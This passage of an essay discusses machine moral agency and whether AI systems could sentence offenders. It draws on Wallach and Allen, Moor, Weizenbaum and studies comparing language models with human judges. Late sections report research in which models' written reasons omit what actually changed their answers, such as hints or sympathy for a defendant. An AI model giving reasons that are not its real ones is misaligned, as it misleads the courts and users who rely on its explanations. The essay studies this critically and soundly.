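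Allen and colleagues set aside genuine ethical agency, which people usually take to require acting intentionally and freely, and ask only that machines act "as if they were moral agents". Some of them are more willing than others to believe that a computer with the right program can properly be said to have a mind, a view that the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI" and attacked. But they agree that engineers can work on acceptable behaviour whether or not machines can have minds.

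The book takes a firmer position. In a passage that Allen posted during an online discussion in 2011, Wallach and Allen write that it "doesn't really matter" whether artificial systems are genuine moral agents, because the engineering objective stays the same (Allen, in *The Future of Moral Machines*). Wallach (2010), reading from the book, compares these systems to chess programs, which win tournaments although nobody gives them credit for it. A machine might likewise make good moral decisions without being responsible for them.

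The chess comparison suits trains better than courts. A winning chess move wins no matter who plays it, but the capacity and standing objections dispute that a criminal sentence is equally good when a machine imposes it. Anyone who applies the comparison to courts has therefore assumed that those objections are wrong.

Allen and Wallach put two complaints about their project into the title of a 2011 chapter, *Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?* The first is that machines only do what people tell them to, so a moral machine is a kind of joke. Allen's usual response is practical. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) says he worries less about whether machines "really" make decisions than about whether they can weigh the factors that matter ethically.

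The charge of abdication is that people will blame the machine and excuse themselves. Wallach and Allen reply in the book that someone who hires a contract killer cannot escape blame by saying that the killer should have had better ethical standards. So calling a machine an agent need not excuse whoever put it to work. Allen adds in the interview that the phrase "artificial moral agent" may even be jarring enough to make users wary.

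The contract killer example shows that two parties can be to blame at once, but not that anyone will be able to identify the second. Wallach and Allen's own evidence suggests that this can be difficult. They note how long investigators took to trace the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to some small O-rings, and they predict that companies may promote an independent legal status for their machines to limit their own liability. A court that bought a sentencing machine would have similar reasons to blame the manufacturer.

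### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen describe moral machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how far a machine acts without direct human oversight. Ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect and respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. In their book's diagram, which Yale Scientific reproduces, moral agency rises as both increase.

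Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine* (2009), calls a machine operationally moral when its designers can predict every situation it will meet and build in the right behaviour. Once they can't, the machine needs functional morality, meaning it has to process moral considerations itself when choosing what to do. Full moral agency is what competent adult humans have. Allen says the boundaries are not meant to be strict, and that the word "functional" is there mainly to acknowledge that a machine's abilities may fall short of ours.

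The computer that blocked Allen's credit card had a fair amount of autonomy, since it refused the card without anyone's approval. It had almost no ethical sensitivity, because it could detect an unusual purchase but had no representation of a driver who might be stranded. Its only morality was a rudimentary form of operational morality, which consisted of a telephone number its designers had provided because they foresaw false alarms.

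The Malaysian sentencing aid has little autonomy, because a magistrate can reject its recommendation. It uses morally relevant facts, such as an offender's age and record, but its designers chose which ones. If a lender had threatened the offender's family, the aid could not take that into account. So this too is operational morality. If a language model read the whole file and identified the threats as a reason for leniency, without being told to look for them, that would be functional morality, even if the magistrate still made the decision.

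At best, a human judge ranks high on both autonomy and sensitivity, and can also answer for the sentence. The diagram makes it look as if such a judge is only further along the same two dimensions than a machine. Weizenbaum would have denied this. He could grant a machine any degree of autonomy and sensitivity and still say that it lacked something a judge needs, because the two dimensions describe what a machine does and a capacity objection concerns something else.

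The philosopher Peter Danielson, who had programmed artificial agents to play cooperative games, thought the book overemphasised autonomy. In his review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he points out that lifts are in effect robot trains, and that they pose no trolley problems because a shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots can be used in a field with strict ethical constraints because a surgeon controls them throughout. By the same reasoning, a court could use a very sensitive machine with no autonomy to point out what a tired magistrate had overlooked.

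### Three ways to build a sentencing machine

Suppose engineers are building a machine to sentence the offender who stole to pay a debt. In a top-down design, they would choose an ethical theory or a set of rules for the machine to apply. Allen sees a clear advantage here, because the ethical commitments are explicit and the machine can cite its rules to explain its decision. The offender could then challenge that explanation on appeal.

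But if the theory is utilitarian, the machine must work out how a fine and three months in prison would each affect the offender, the employer, the lender, other potential thieves and everyone these people affect in turn. Allen calls this a "computational black hole". If the engineers use several rules instead, the rules conflict. Stealing from an employer makes a theft worse and acting under threat makes it more excusable, so a further rule would have to set how much each counts. Allen does not think any higher principle settles all such conflicts.

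*Moral Machines* concludes that top-down theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". A sentencing court can take weeks, so the lack of time matters less there than on a railway, but the rules conflict just as badly. Danielson thought Wallach and Allen had given up too early. He cites two programmers who started from widely shared judgments about trolley cases. These judgments fitted the principle of double effect, which says roughly that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means. The programmers wrote a logic program that applies the principle and gives its reasons. People probably agree less about what a thief deserves than about trolley cases.

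In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or from trial and error. Engineers might train it on thousands of past sentencing decisions. Such a machine can adapt to new cases on limited information, but Allen warns that in a complex system it is often unclear why a particular outcome occurred. An offender sentenced to nine months would not know what to dispute. The machine would also learn past judges' mistakes. Allen and colleagues compare this kind of training to raising children, and question how reliable it would be with machines, since moral upbringing often fails with humans.

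This part of their work has dated most. In 2009 Wallach thought that learning algorithms could not match even the learning of very young children. Engineers have since built language models that can read a case file and write reasons for a criminal sentence in competent legal prose. These models do not resolve Allen's worry, because the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced the sentence.

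Wallach and Allen favour a hybrid of training and explicit principles, which they compare to Aristotle's account of virtue. Training gives the machine sound first reactions. The machine then checks the results of its decisions against the principles, and revises its reactions or the principles. A sentencing machine might learn a year later that an offender's children had gone into care, check this against a principle about not punishing the innocent, and treat the next parent differently. Allen admits that this is a very hard problem, and perhaps the point at which the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction". Even if it worked, the lesson would come too late for the first family, as it would with a human judge.

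Researchers are still trying such combinations. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds explicit moral reasons to a system that learns from rewards, partly because no ethical theory is accepted widely enough to build in directly. In a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Stenseke argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up.

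### Judgment without principles

Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher known for arguing that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, challenged Allen in the 2011 discussion. Dancy thought people want a machine that picks the most appropriate option in complicated and unfamiliar situations. He considered moral principles only one theory of how to do that, and thought it was a mistake to ask for machines that follow them.

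Dancy's example was negligence. No general criteria determine whether someone was negligent, but people who understand the concept can tell case by case, and Dancy approved of American tort law for leaving the matter to juries. He also thought that no rules settle whether the negligence was culpable or what the response to it should be. A sentencing judge faces similar questions.

Allen largely agreed. He replied that ethical theories may serve mainly to pick out features worth looking at afterwards, such as people's welfare or whether someone received respect. A feature that mattered in one case might matter in the next, but need not. However, he took Dancy to be saying that nobody knew how to build machines with subtle judgment and that nobody should try. Dancy corrected him, saying that nobody knew how to build machines that follow principles in the right way, but that machines with subtle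 judgment might be possible. He had already suggested that networks that learn from examples could pick up such judgment from past cases, much as children do under guidance.

Allen still thought it was an open question how far a more rule-bound system could get. He mentioned the board game Go, which the best programs then played at the level of advanced amateurs. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that relied on learned networks, beat one of the world's best players. This supports Dancy's view of the task, at least for Go. Sentencing is harder to learn this way because a court has no clear result, like the win or loss that ends every game of Go, to show whether it chose the right sentence.

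The exchange also weakens Weizenbaum's contrast between judgment and calculation. If Dancy is right, Weizenbaum was correct that good judges do not derive their verdicts from rules. But a network that has learned from cases may contain no rule about negligence either, and it still calculates. Dancy wrote that wise people regret the good they had to sacrifice, but that a machine only has to choose well, so he did not think it would need an inner life.

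### From disqualification to design requirement

Weizenbaum refused to list what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, but Wallach and Allen in effect wrote that list. They call its items suprarational faculties, meaning abilities other than reasoning that moral decisions may require. A philosopher might argue that machines cannot judge because moral judgment needs emotions and machines have none. Wallach and Allen take seriously the premise that moral judgment needs emotions, and they ask what emotions do in a decision and whether engineers could get a machine to do the same.

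Wallach (2007) suggests that human reasoning may rest on the emotions, because our constant likes and dislikes shape what we think is worth considering. Even so, many machines might need only to read people's emotions. Allen argues that this ability is useful because a robot should reconsider an action that makes someone angry or sad. He does not mean that the robot should always give way. That would be a problem in a court, where most sentences upset somebody. He also sees a danger that people may overestimate the empathy of robots such as Kismet, built at MIT, which looks sad when a person does.

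Wallach describes social skill as the ability to recognise social cues and to give cues that others understand. A sentencing machine might need it to notice that the offender went quiet whenever anyone mentioned the lender. It would also need what psychologists call a theory of mind, an understanding that other people have their own beliefs and intentions. Otherwise it could not tell a frightened debtor from a calculating thief. At Yale, the roboticist Brian Scassellati was trying to give a robot the theory of mind of a one-year-old.

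Wallach concedes that some forms of moral reasoning require a body that interacts with the world, and that computers without one cannot make the decisions that depend on them. He says this might not matter for trains or investments, but it would for many systems that deal directly with people. He does not say whether sentencing requires this kind of reasoning. If it does, a machine that sentences people would have to be a robot rather than software on a court's server.

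Engineers approach consciousness by dividing it into separate abilities. The computer scientist Igor Aleksander proposed five requirements for it, including the abilities to plan and to imagine. Engineers then break planning into smaller and smaller tasks, build machines that can do each one, and hope to reassemble them. Wallach points out that no one will know whether the theory behind the division was right until the parts are reassembled, and he adds that many people think such theories are wrong. A critic could accept every step and still say that the finished machine performs the functions of consciousness without being conscious. This objection made no practical difference for Wallach and Allen's purposes in 2009, since machines that affect people would need some moral decision-making whether or not they were conscious.

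Wallach later sounded more cautious. In *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, Shelton (2016) asked him whether people can build machines that make moral decisions. He said that machines can certainly factor in moral considerations in very limited contexts, but that explicit moral judgment in many different contexts depends on fully understanding the situation, which "will require that intelligent machines have consciousness". In a talk for the Carnegie Council around 2018, he doubted that science could yet show whether machines can fully realise human capabilities. He also said that robots should not pretend to have empathy they cannot feel.

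This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, because in 2009 Wallach had already listed consciousness among the faculties essential for much moral decision-making. In the 2011 discussion, Allen thought some aspects of consciousness, such as the felt quality of experience, were too contentious to use as a test of moral agency.

Wallach's 2016 claim is about how well machines can judge, though it is easily mistaken for a capacity objection. He says that a machine needs consciousness to understand, and needs to understand to judge well. So he is predicting that no unconscious machine would match the best human judge across many kinds of case. If one did, he would lose his reason for requiring consciousness. Language models now give moral advice on almost any situation a user describes, which is some evidence against the prediction, though people dispute how much the models understand.

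### The moral Turing test

Engineers who try to build machines that act as if they were moral need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered adapting Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. An interrogator would discuss morality with a human and a machine, and the machine would pass if the interrogator could not tell them apart.

Because this rewards a talent for conversation, they also described a version based on conduct. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance. Unlike Volokh's panel of experts, which scores the work, this interrogator only guesses who did it. A machine could therefore fail by being too good; for example, the interrogator would soon identify one that never gave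 identical offenders different sentences.

A comparative version avoids this problem. The interrogator says which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if it is not judged worse than the human overall. Its inventors doubted this version too. Humans often behave badly, and people may reasonably expect a machine to behave better. A machine could also pass after imposing a few appalling sentences if the rest were good enough.

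The equal-performance test avoids some of these difficulties, partly because it covers reasons as well as verdicts. Two magistrates may each impose a nine-month sentence, one after careful thought and the other out of spite, and a description of their actions alone would not distinguish them. Philosophers still argue about the original idea, which Bohn defends in *The Moral Turing Test*, and researchers have since run versions of it with real participants. Even a perfect result would not settle whether a judge needs anything besides good performance.

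### Whether anyone needs such machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject six reasons for building machines that make moral decisions. One is that such machines are "in a weak sense, inevitable", a phrase they quote from Allen and Wallach's 2011 chapter.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly reply that being in a morally charged situation differs from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is surrounded by vulnerable people, and trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody requires it to reason about ethics. The program Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, yet the human operator makes the decision. Where a machine might hurt people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins want it made safe or restricted in where it works, as engineers do with lawnmowers.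 They think the word "moral" misleads people into believing that a machine cares about them, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) replies that van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent too narrowly, since it need not resemble a human one. In engineering, moral reasoning can just mean choosing between options within constraints that people generally regard as moral. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, weigh the arguments on both sides and find strong reasons to continue developing such machines responsibly. The dispute is partly about definitions, and Wallach and Allen meant functional morality to be a more modest claim than van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear.

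Their distinction still matters for courts. A machine that passes sentence has a moral role by definition, and engineers cannot simply make it safe, because every sentence it might impose seriously affects someone. Wallach and Allen are right that if a court lets a machine decide, the machine should be sensitive to moral considerations, but the court does not have to let it decide. Their argument starts from the claim that machines already make the choices. This is true of credit cards but much less true of prison sentences, which human judges still sign in Malaysia and Shenzhen.

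Allen doubted that humans would keep supervising machines for long. When the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggested in the 2011 discussion that they should, and that operational morality might then be enough, Allen replied that many existing systems already run without supervision and that the market may drive out supervised ones because they are more expensive. He also denied that simple machines must do worse than people, citing software that makes treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. Cost may well end human supervision of deliveries by driverless car. Courts have budgets too, but a legislature can forbid them to use unsupervised machines.

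Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, finds that *Moral Machines* leaves important questions about the moral development of machines unanswered. We take great care over the moral development of children because we hope that they will become full moral agents. Wallach and Allen do discuss theories of how children learn right from wrong, as models for training machines, but they give no account of the period before that learning is complete. Parents give a child more responsibility as the child becomes ready for it, whereas a partly trained machine might be put straight to work in a courtroom, and its owner could install copies in a hundred others.

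Danielson thought that, for the foreseeable future, dogs were a more useful model for machines than people were. We trust a dog to follow some rules under some temptations, and its owner remains responsible. This model suits a delivery robot but is too limited for a judge, because a judge has to decide what other people's conduct deserves, and we don't expect dogs to do that.

### An answer to Weizenbaum, or another question

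Functional morality partly answers Weizenbaum. A machine that applied explicit principles and cited them truthfully would give an offender something to dispute, which the Pentagon's systems did not. The work on suprarational faculties also partly answers his argument from upbringing, since it tries to supply by design what people acquire by growing up among others. But it can do so only as far as the results show in behaviour, and Weizenbaum's objection rested on something that need not show in behaviour.

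Functional morality doesn't answer Weizenbaum's arguments about the whole person and about patients' self-image, because it makes no claim about a machine's inner attitudes or about how people come to see themselves. In the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding, which programmers can reduce to computation, from choosing, which is the product of judgment. Wallach and Allen propose ways for machines to decide better, and to that extent they address a different question from his.

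In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, the philosopher Anthony Beavers describes how a word's meaning can change unnoticed. He writes that people used to connect thinking with insight and wisdom, but now call a phone smart without thinking it wise. The same could happen to "moral" if engineers use it for machines that only behave acceptably. Wallach and Allen try to prevent this by putting "artificial" or "functional" in front of such words, though "smart" lost its older associations without anybody intending it.

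Weizenbaum distrusted people who dictate the questions, and he would have recognised the pattern. The question "how can it decide better?" is fair for the computer that blocked Allen's card, because it was already deciding, but premature for a court that has not yet handed sentencing to a machine. Wallach does not always start with that question. In his Carnegie Council talk, he asks whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all, and when, and for what. In 2016 he called for a presidential order declaring that lethal autonomous weapons violate international humanitarian law. He evidently thinks that people should keep at least one kind of decision from machines, but functional morality provides no way to tell whether sentencing is another.

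## Objections that better machines could answer

Three years after Weizenbaum's book appeared, Moor (1979), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a general way to decide which decisions to keep from machines. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, he argued that people should find out how well a computer makes a given kind of decision before arguing about whether to let it.

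1. How well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question, and people can gather evidence about it.
2. People should judge the use of computers by how well it serves their basic goals and values, such as reducing suffering and finding the truth.
3. So if a computer's decisions would serve those goals better than a person's, people should let the computer decide.
4. The exception is the choice of basic goals and values themselves. There is nothing further to measure that choice against, and people want computers to work for human ends, so computers should never make it.

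Evidence of a computer's competence can come from its record or from the justifications it gives. The record is usually enough when standards are clear, so a gambler who keeps picking winning horses doesn't need to explain how. When standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, people can't just count the right answers and have to look at the reasons. Moor gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for infections and could explain how it had reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

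Sentencing is at the fuzzy end, so a machine judge would have to pass Moor's test largely on its reasons. Weizenbaum had said that computers would reach even correct verdicts on bases nobody should accept. Moor asked whether "bases" meant the machine's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and thought that Weizenbaum had shown neither to be necessarily unacceptable. A computer that never has an infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. (Infections suit Moor's case better than reproaches do, since the patient's recovery shows whether the doctor was right.)

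Moor's argument is very practical, but his exception is an objection about standing rather than competence. He would exclude even a computer that reasoned superbly about values, because we want it to pursue our ends and not to replace them. The same reason applies equally to the visitor from another planet, who might be wise and kind and still have no standing to decide what human beings should live for.

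Moor thought the exception would rule out little, since people rarely change their basic values. But he extended it to priorities among values, and sentencing judges have to set those all the time. If the law allows prison but a judge only fines the offender who stole to pay a debt, the judge has probably given mercy some priority over deterrence. A later paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that his exception is impossible to follow, because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. Moor could reply that legislatures set the priorities and judges only apply them. That reply works for a parking fine, but not for a law that allows anything from a fine to several months in prison.

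Outside the exception, Moor thinks evidence should settle every case. People commonly complain that machine judges miss relevant facts, that they are inconsistent, that they are biased, and that nobody can tell how they reach their verdicts. All four complaints are about competence in his sense.

### Facts a machine lacks and facts it ignores

If the file omits the lender's threats, a machine that only reads the file will miss them. Engineers would need to build a machine that notices gaps in a story, asks about them, and weighs conflicting answers as well as a good judge does. The length of legal documents used to be part of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, could take in about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, fewer than some trial judgments contain. Newer models can read such judgments whole. Finding facts that nobody has written down is harder, and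 Liu's doubt that the Shenzhen model can yet establish facts from complex evidence concerned this task.

A machine may also receive a fact but give it no weight. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) studied this using an appeal that American federal judges and law students had decided in earlier experiments. The first version of the study was circulated in January 2025.

The appeal came from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army, had supported the Bosnian Serb army, which attacked Muslim civilians. A trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The main issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he directed his help towards the crimes themselves and not just towards the army that committed them.

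Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a version of this appeal. The versions differed in two ways, one of which was the earlier decision the judges received. Some received a decision that specific direction is unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that treated it as necessary, which favoured reversal. Neither decision was binding, but courts usually take such precedents seriously.

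The defendant also varied between two invented men. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A defendant's conduct after a war is not part of the legal definition of aiding and abetting, so a judge who strictly followed the law would ignore it.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. Posner and Saran then ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, using summaries of the longest documents. The table shows the approximate share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results in *Judge AI*.

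| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Remorseless | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Remorseless | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about the remorseful defendant whose conviction the precedent supported. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while most judges reversed it. Across all four versions, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but their rates of upholding the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Like the students, GPT-4o followed the precedent and paid no significant attention to the defendant's character.

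GPT-4o followed precedent less strictly than this suggests. Even when the precedent favoured reversal, it upheld about three convictions in four, possibly because appeal courts usually uphold convictions. The sample of judges was also small, averaging fewer than eight per version. But in a larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), 299 judges in seven countries decided an international criminal appeal, and precedent also had barely any detectable effect.

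Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse for the crimes. They also asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges look beyond formal rules to morals and policy. It still upheld Horvat's conviction and gave policy reasons.

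Posner and Saran then reran the original experiment fourteen times, mostly with newer models. Twelve reruns produced results closer to the students' than to the judges', and both exceptions used GPT-4.1. The defendant's character made a difference in half of the reruns where the model read the full documents, although in one of these Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the remorseful defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it worked from summaries. This seems unlikely, because by their own account the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

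*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) is a blog post that the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited. It suggests that judging may need a human form of judgment that AI "by its nature" cannot replicate. But Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the remorseful defendant, as the judges had, so machines can give weight to a defendant's character, whatever else they lack by nature.

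### Whether strictness is a fault

Because a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann in which 61 federal judges had decided a case about a car accident. A court had valued a badly injured passenger's pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied. Those sitting in Wyoming had a firm rule to apply the law of the place of the accident. Those in South Dakota had a looser standard, which the experimenters took to favour the state where the driver and passenger had both lived.

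GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Other models ranged from 50% to 92%. Neither the judges nor any of the models showed a significant preference for the more sympathetic party.

Some of the judges made mistakes. Of the 17 who wrongly chose Nebraska law under the South Dakota standard, nine looked at where the parties lived by the time of the trial instead of where they lived at the time of the accident. Others may have avoided Kansas law because they disliked its cap. Kansas law was the correct answer for 46% of the judges, but only 31% applied it, though the sample is too small to be sure that the cap was the reason. Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure was an error, because the South Dakota standard leaves judges some discretion.

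In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran lean towards seeing the model's strictness as a defect. They argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, law students would be too, since the students decided in much the same way as the model. But the experiment tests only a small part of judging, so a machine that resembles students on that part isn't necessarily a bad judge. Students may be worse than professionals at running a trial or spotting a liar and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charitable work when the question is what a crime consists of.

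The damages cap makes a stronger case for flexibility. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Supreme Court of Kansas did so in 2019, after the experiment. Judges who avoided the cap in the experiment reached a result that the court later reached openly. GPT-5 would have kept applying the cap until someone else changed the law.

Still, sometimes no one benefits when judges depart from the law. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Many judges also considered how serious the crime was. The study estimated that a statistical model could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

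A judge can also apply a bad law while objecting to it. In a 2025 discussion of *Judge AI* with Rapoport in the ABI Journal, Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, said that if the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it", perhaps with a footnote explaining the problem. Norton might also urge the higher court to reconsider. A machine could write such a footnote too. Objecting openly seems better than silently departing from the law or silently obeying it, because other people can see the disagreement and act on it.

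Strictness is a merit when a judge has to decide what the law requires, and it need not make the judge harsh. Judges must normally consider an offender's circumstances when sentencing, so a machine that ignored the lender's threats would be misapplying the law. Posner and Saran did not ask the model to pass a sentence in either of their experiments. If the best human judge would sometimes depart from a rule, a machine that never did would fall short. This would be a technical limit, since engineers could try to train a machine to depart from rules in the same cases.

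### Consistency and the person who is judged once

A machine is inconsistent if it gives different answers to the same case, or to the same case worded differently. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked several models which party should win a series of legal disputes. Some models changed their answer on up to half of the questions when asked again in identical words. To fix this, engineers would need to build a machine that gives the same correct verdict each time a case is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning.

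GPT-5 did this in the accident case, even after Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. But the case posed one well-defined legal question, and a model may be less consistent when it has to weigh everything in an offender's file.

Suppose a sentencing machine gets 97% of cases right on a single try, but only 86% right every time when it is rerun and the wording is changed in harmless ways. The court could reasonably care about the 97%, because it hears thousands of cases and wants to know how many it will get wrong. But an offender has only one case, and if it is among the other 14 in 100, the machine's reliability in the 86 doesn't help. The sentence might be right or wrong depending on how the file was worded or on the particular run, and the offender would have no way of knowing whether their case was one of the 14. A test that ran each case only once would not reveal the 86% figure.

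The minimum standard of human judging may also be quite low. In the seven-country study, legally irrelevant traits of the defendant and a sentence length mentioned in the materials apparently influenced the judges' decisions more than precedent did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that all the models it tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately when properly prompted. The result certainly suggests that models can sentence more uniformly, but not necessarily more accurately, because the average itself may be wrong. If most of the judges were too harsh, a model that stayed close to their average would be consistently too harsh.

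GPT-4.1 shows that a model can be consistent and still wrong. In the accident case, it followed the South Dakota standard every time but never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it favoured the law of the state where both parties had lived, whatever the instructions. A human judge with such a fixed preference would affect one courtroom, and a different judge would hear the appeal. If every court used the same model, they would all make the same mistake, and an appeal to a second copy would probably repeat it. This too is an engineering problem, since courts could reduce the risk by using a different model for appeals.

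### Bias, and a limit that binds every judge

For years the argument about biased machines centred on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both could be right, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 with an equation that connects the two measures:

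FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group who will in fact reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of those who will not reoffend whom the judge wrongly marks as high risk.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of those marked as high risk who do reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of those who will reoffend whom the judge fails to mark.

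Suppose a judge assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend. The judge marks 350 of them as high risk and misses 150. Since only 70% of the people marked will reoffend, the judge must have marked 500 people in total, including 150 of the 500 who will not reoffend, or 30%. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people will reoffend, and the judge marks 140 of them. Since those 140 are again 70% of the people marked, the judge must have marked 200 in total, including 60 of the 800 who will not reoffend, or 7.5%.

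So a harmless person in the higher-rate group is four times as likely to be put on the high-risk list, although the judge is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures. The arithmetic is the same whether the judge is a program, a magistrate or the visitor from another planet. It also applies to verdicts of guilt, if p is the share of defendants who really are guilty. The problem would disappear if the judge never wrongly marked anyone or if the base rates were equal. Otherwise, equal false positive rates require a difference between the groups in PPV or FNR.

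Better engineering can't remove the trade-off unless it reaches that perfection. Human judges face the same trade-off, so it is no reason to prefer them. Somebody still has to choose which inequality to accept, and a programmer can easily make that choice without noticing. It requires setting priorities among values, which is the kind of decision Moor wanted to keep from computers. A separate problem is that courts usually estimate base rates from arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. Better data would help with that.

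Other kinds of bias can be removed. If changing only a defendant's race changes the verdict, the judge has a bias that a better judge would not have, and researchers can test for it by running the same case twice. Posner and Saran's experiments use this method but vary how sympathetic a party is instead of race. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no bias, and GPT-4o showed less than the judges did in the war-crimes appeal. The remorseful defendant in that appeal was also a Croat and the remorseless one a Serb, so nobody can tell how much of the judges' reaction was to nationality. Neither experiment shows how the models would treat defendants of different races.

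### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

COMPAS was opaque partly because its owner kept the workings secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin nevertheless ruled in 2016 that courts could consider its scores in sentencing, subject to warnings. A legislature could end that sort of secrecy by requiring disclosure. Programs that nobody can follow even with full access, which worried Weizenbaum in 1972, are a harder problem, and language models are an extreme case. Unlike the Pentagon's systems, they will produce an explanation for any verdict on request, usually in good legal prose, but it is hard to know whether the explanation is true.

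Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning included that fact. On average, it did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have replaced both, but the doubt persists. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of AI systems in an April 2026 lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

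In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war-crimes conviction as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, and the defendant's character began to affect its answers. They report that it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was remorseful, whereas the judges leaned the other way. Its written reasons never mentioned sympathy.

The judges' decisions depended heavily on which defendant they had in front of them, but their written reasons were about precedent, other legal points and policy. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it, perhaps because they were short of time. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way. Judges rarely acknowledged that anything other than the law had influenced them, though one in the accident case brought up the "sympathy scale" and admitted that it was not a legal consideration.

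So human judges' reasons may not reflect how they decided, which weakens the objection that machines are opaque and people are transparent. Opacity in machines is still a problem, because Moor's test relies on justifications where standards are fuzzy. A good justification for one sentence is little evidence about the next if something else produced the decision. Moor thought we don't need to look inside a machine that performs reliably, though he allowed that doing so could be very useful in practice.

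A court could check a machine's reasons against its behaviour. To test a claim that an offender's accent played no part, the court could change the accent in the file, run the case again and see whether the sentence changes. If a lender's threats supposedly reduced the offender's sentence by two months, removing them from the file should add about two months. The court could run such tests a thousand times before passing sentence, which is impossible with a human judge, who would remember the first hearing. The method only finds influences that somebody thinks to test for, but it could make a machine's reasons easier to check than a magistrate's.

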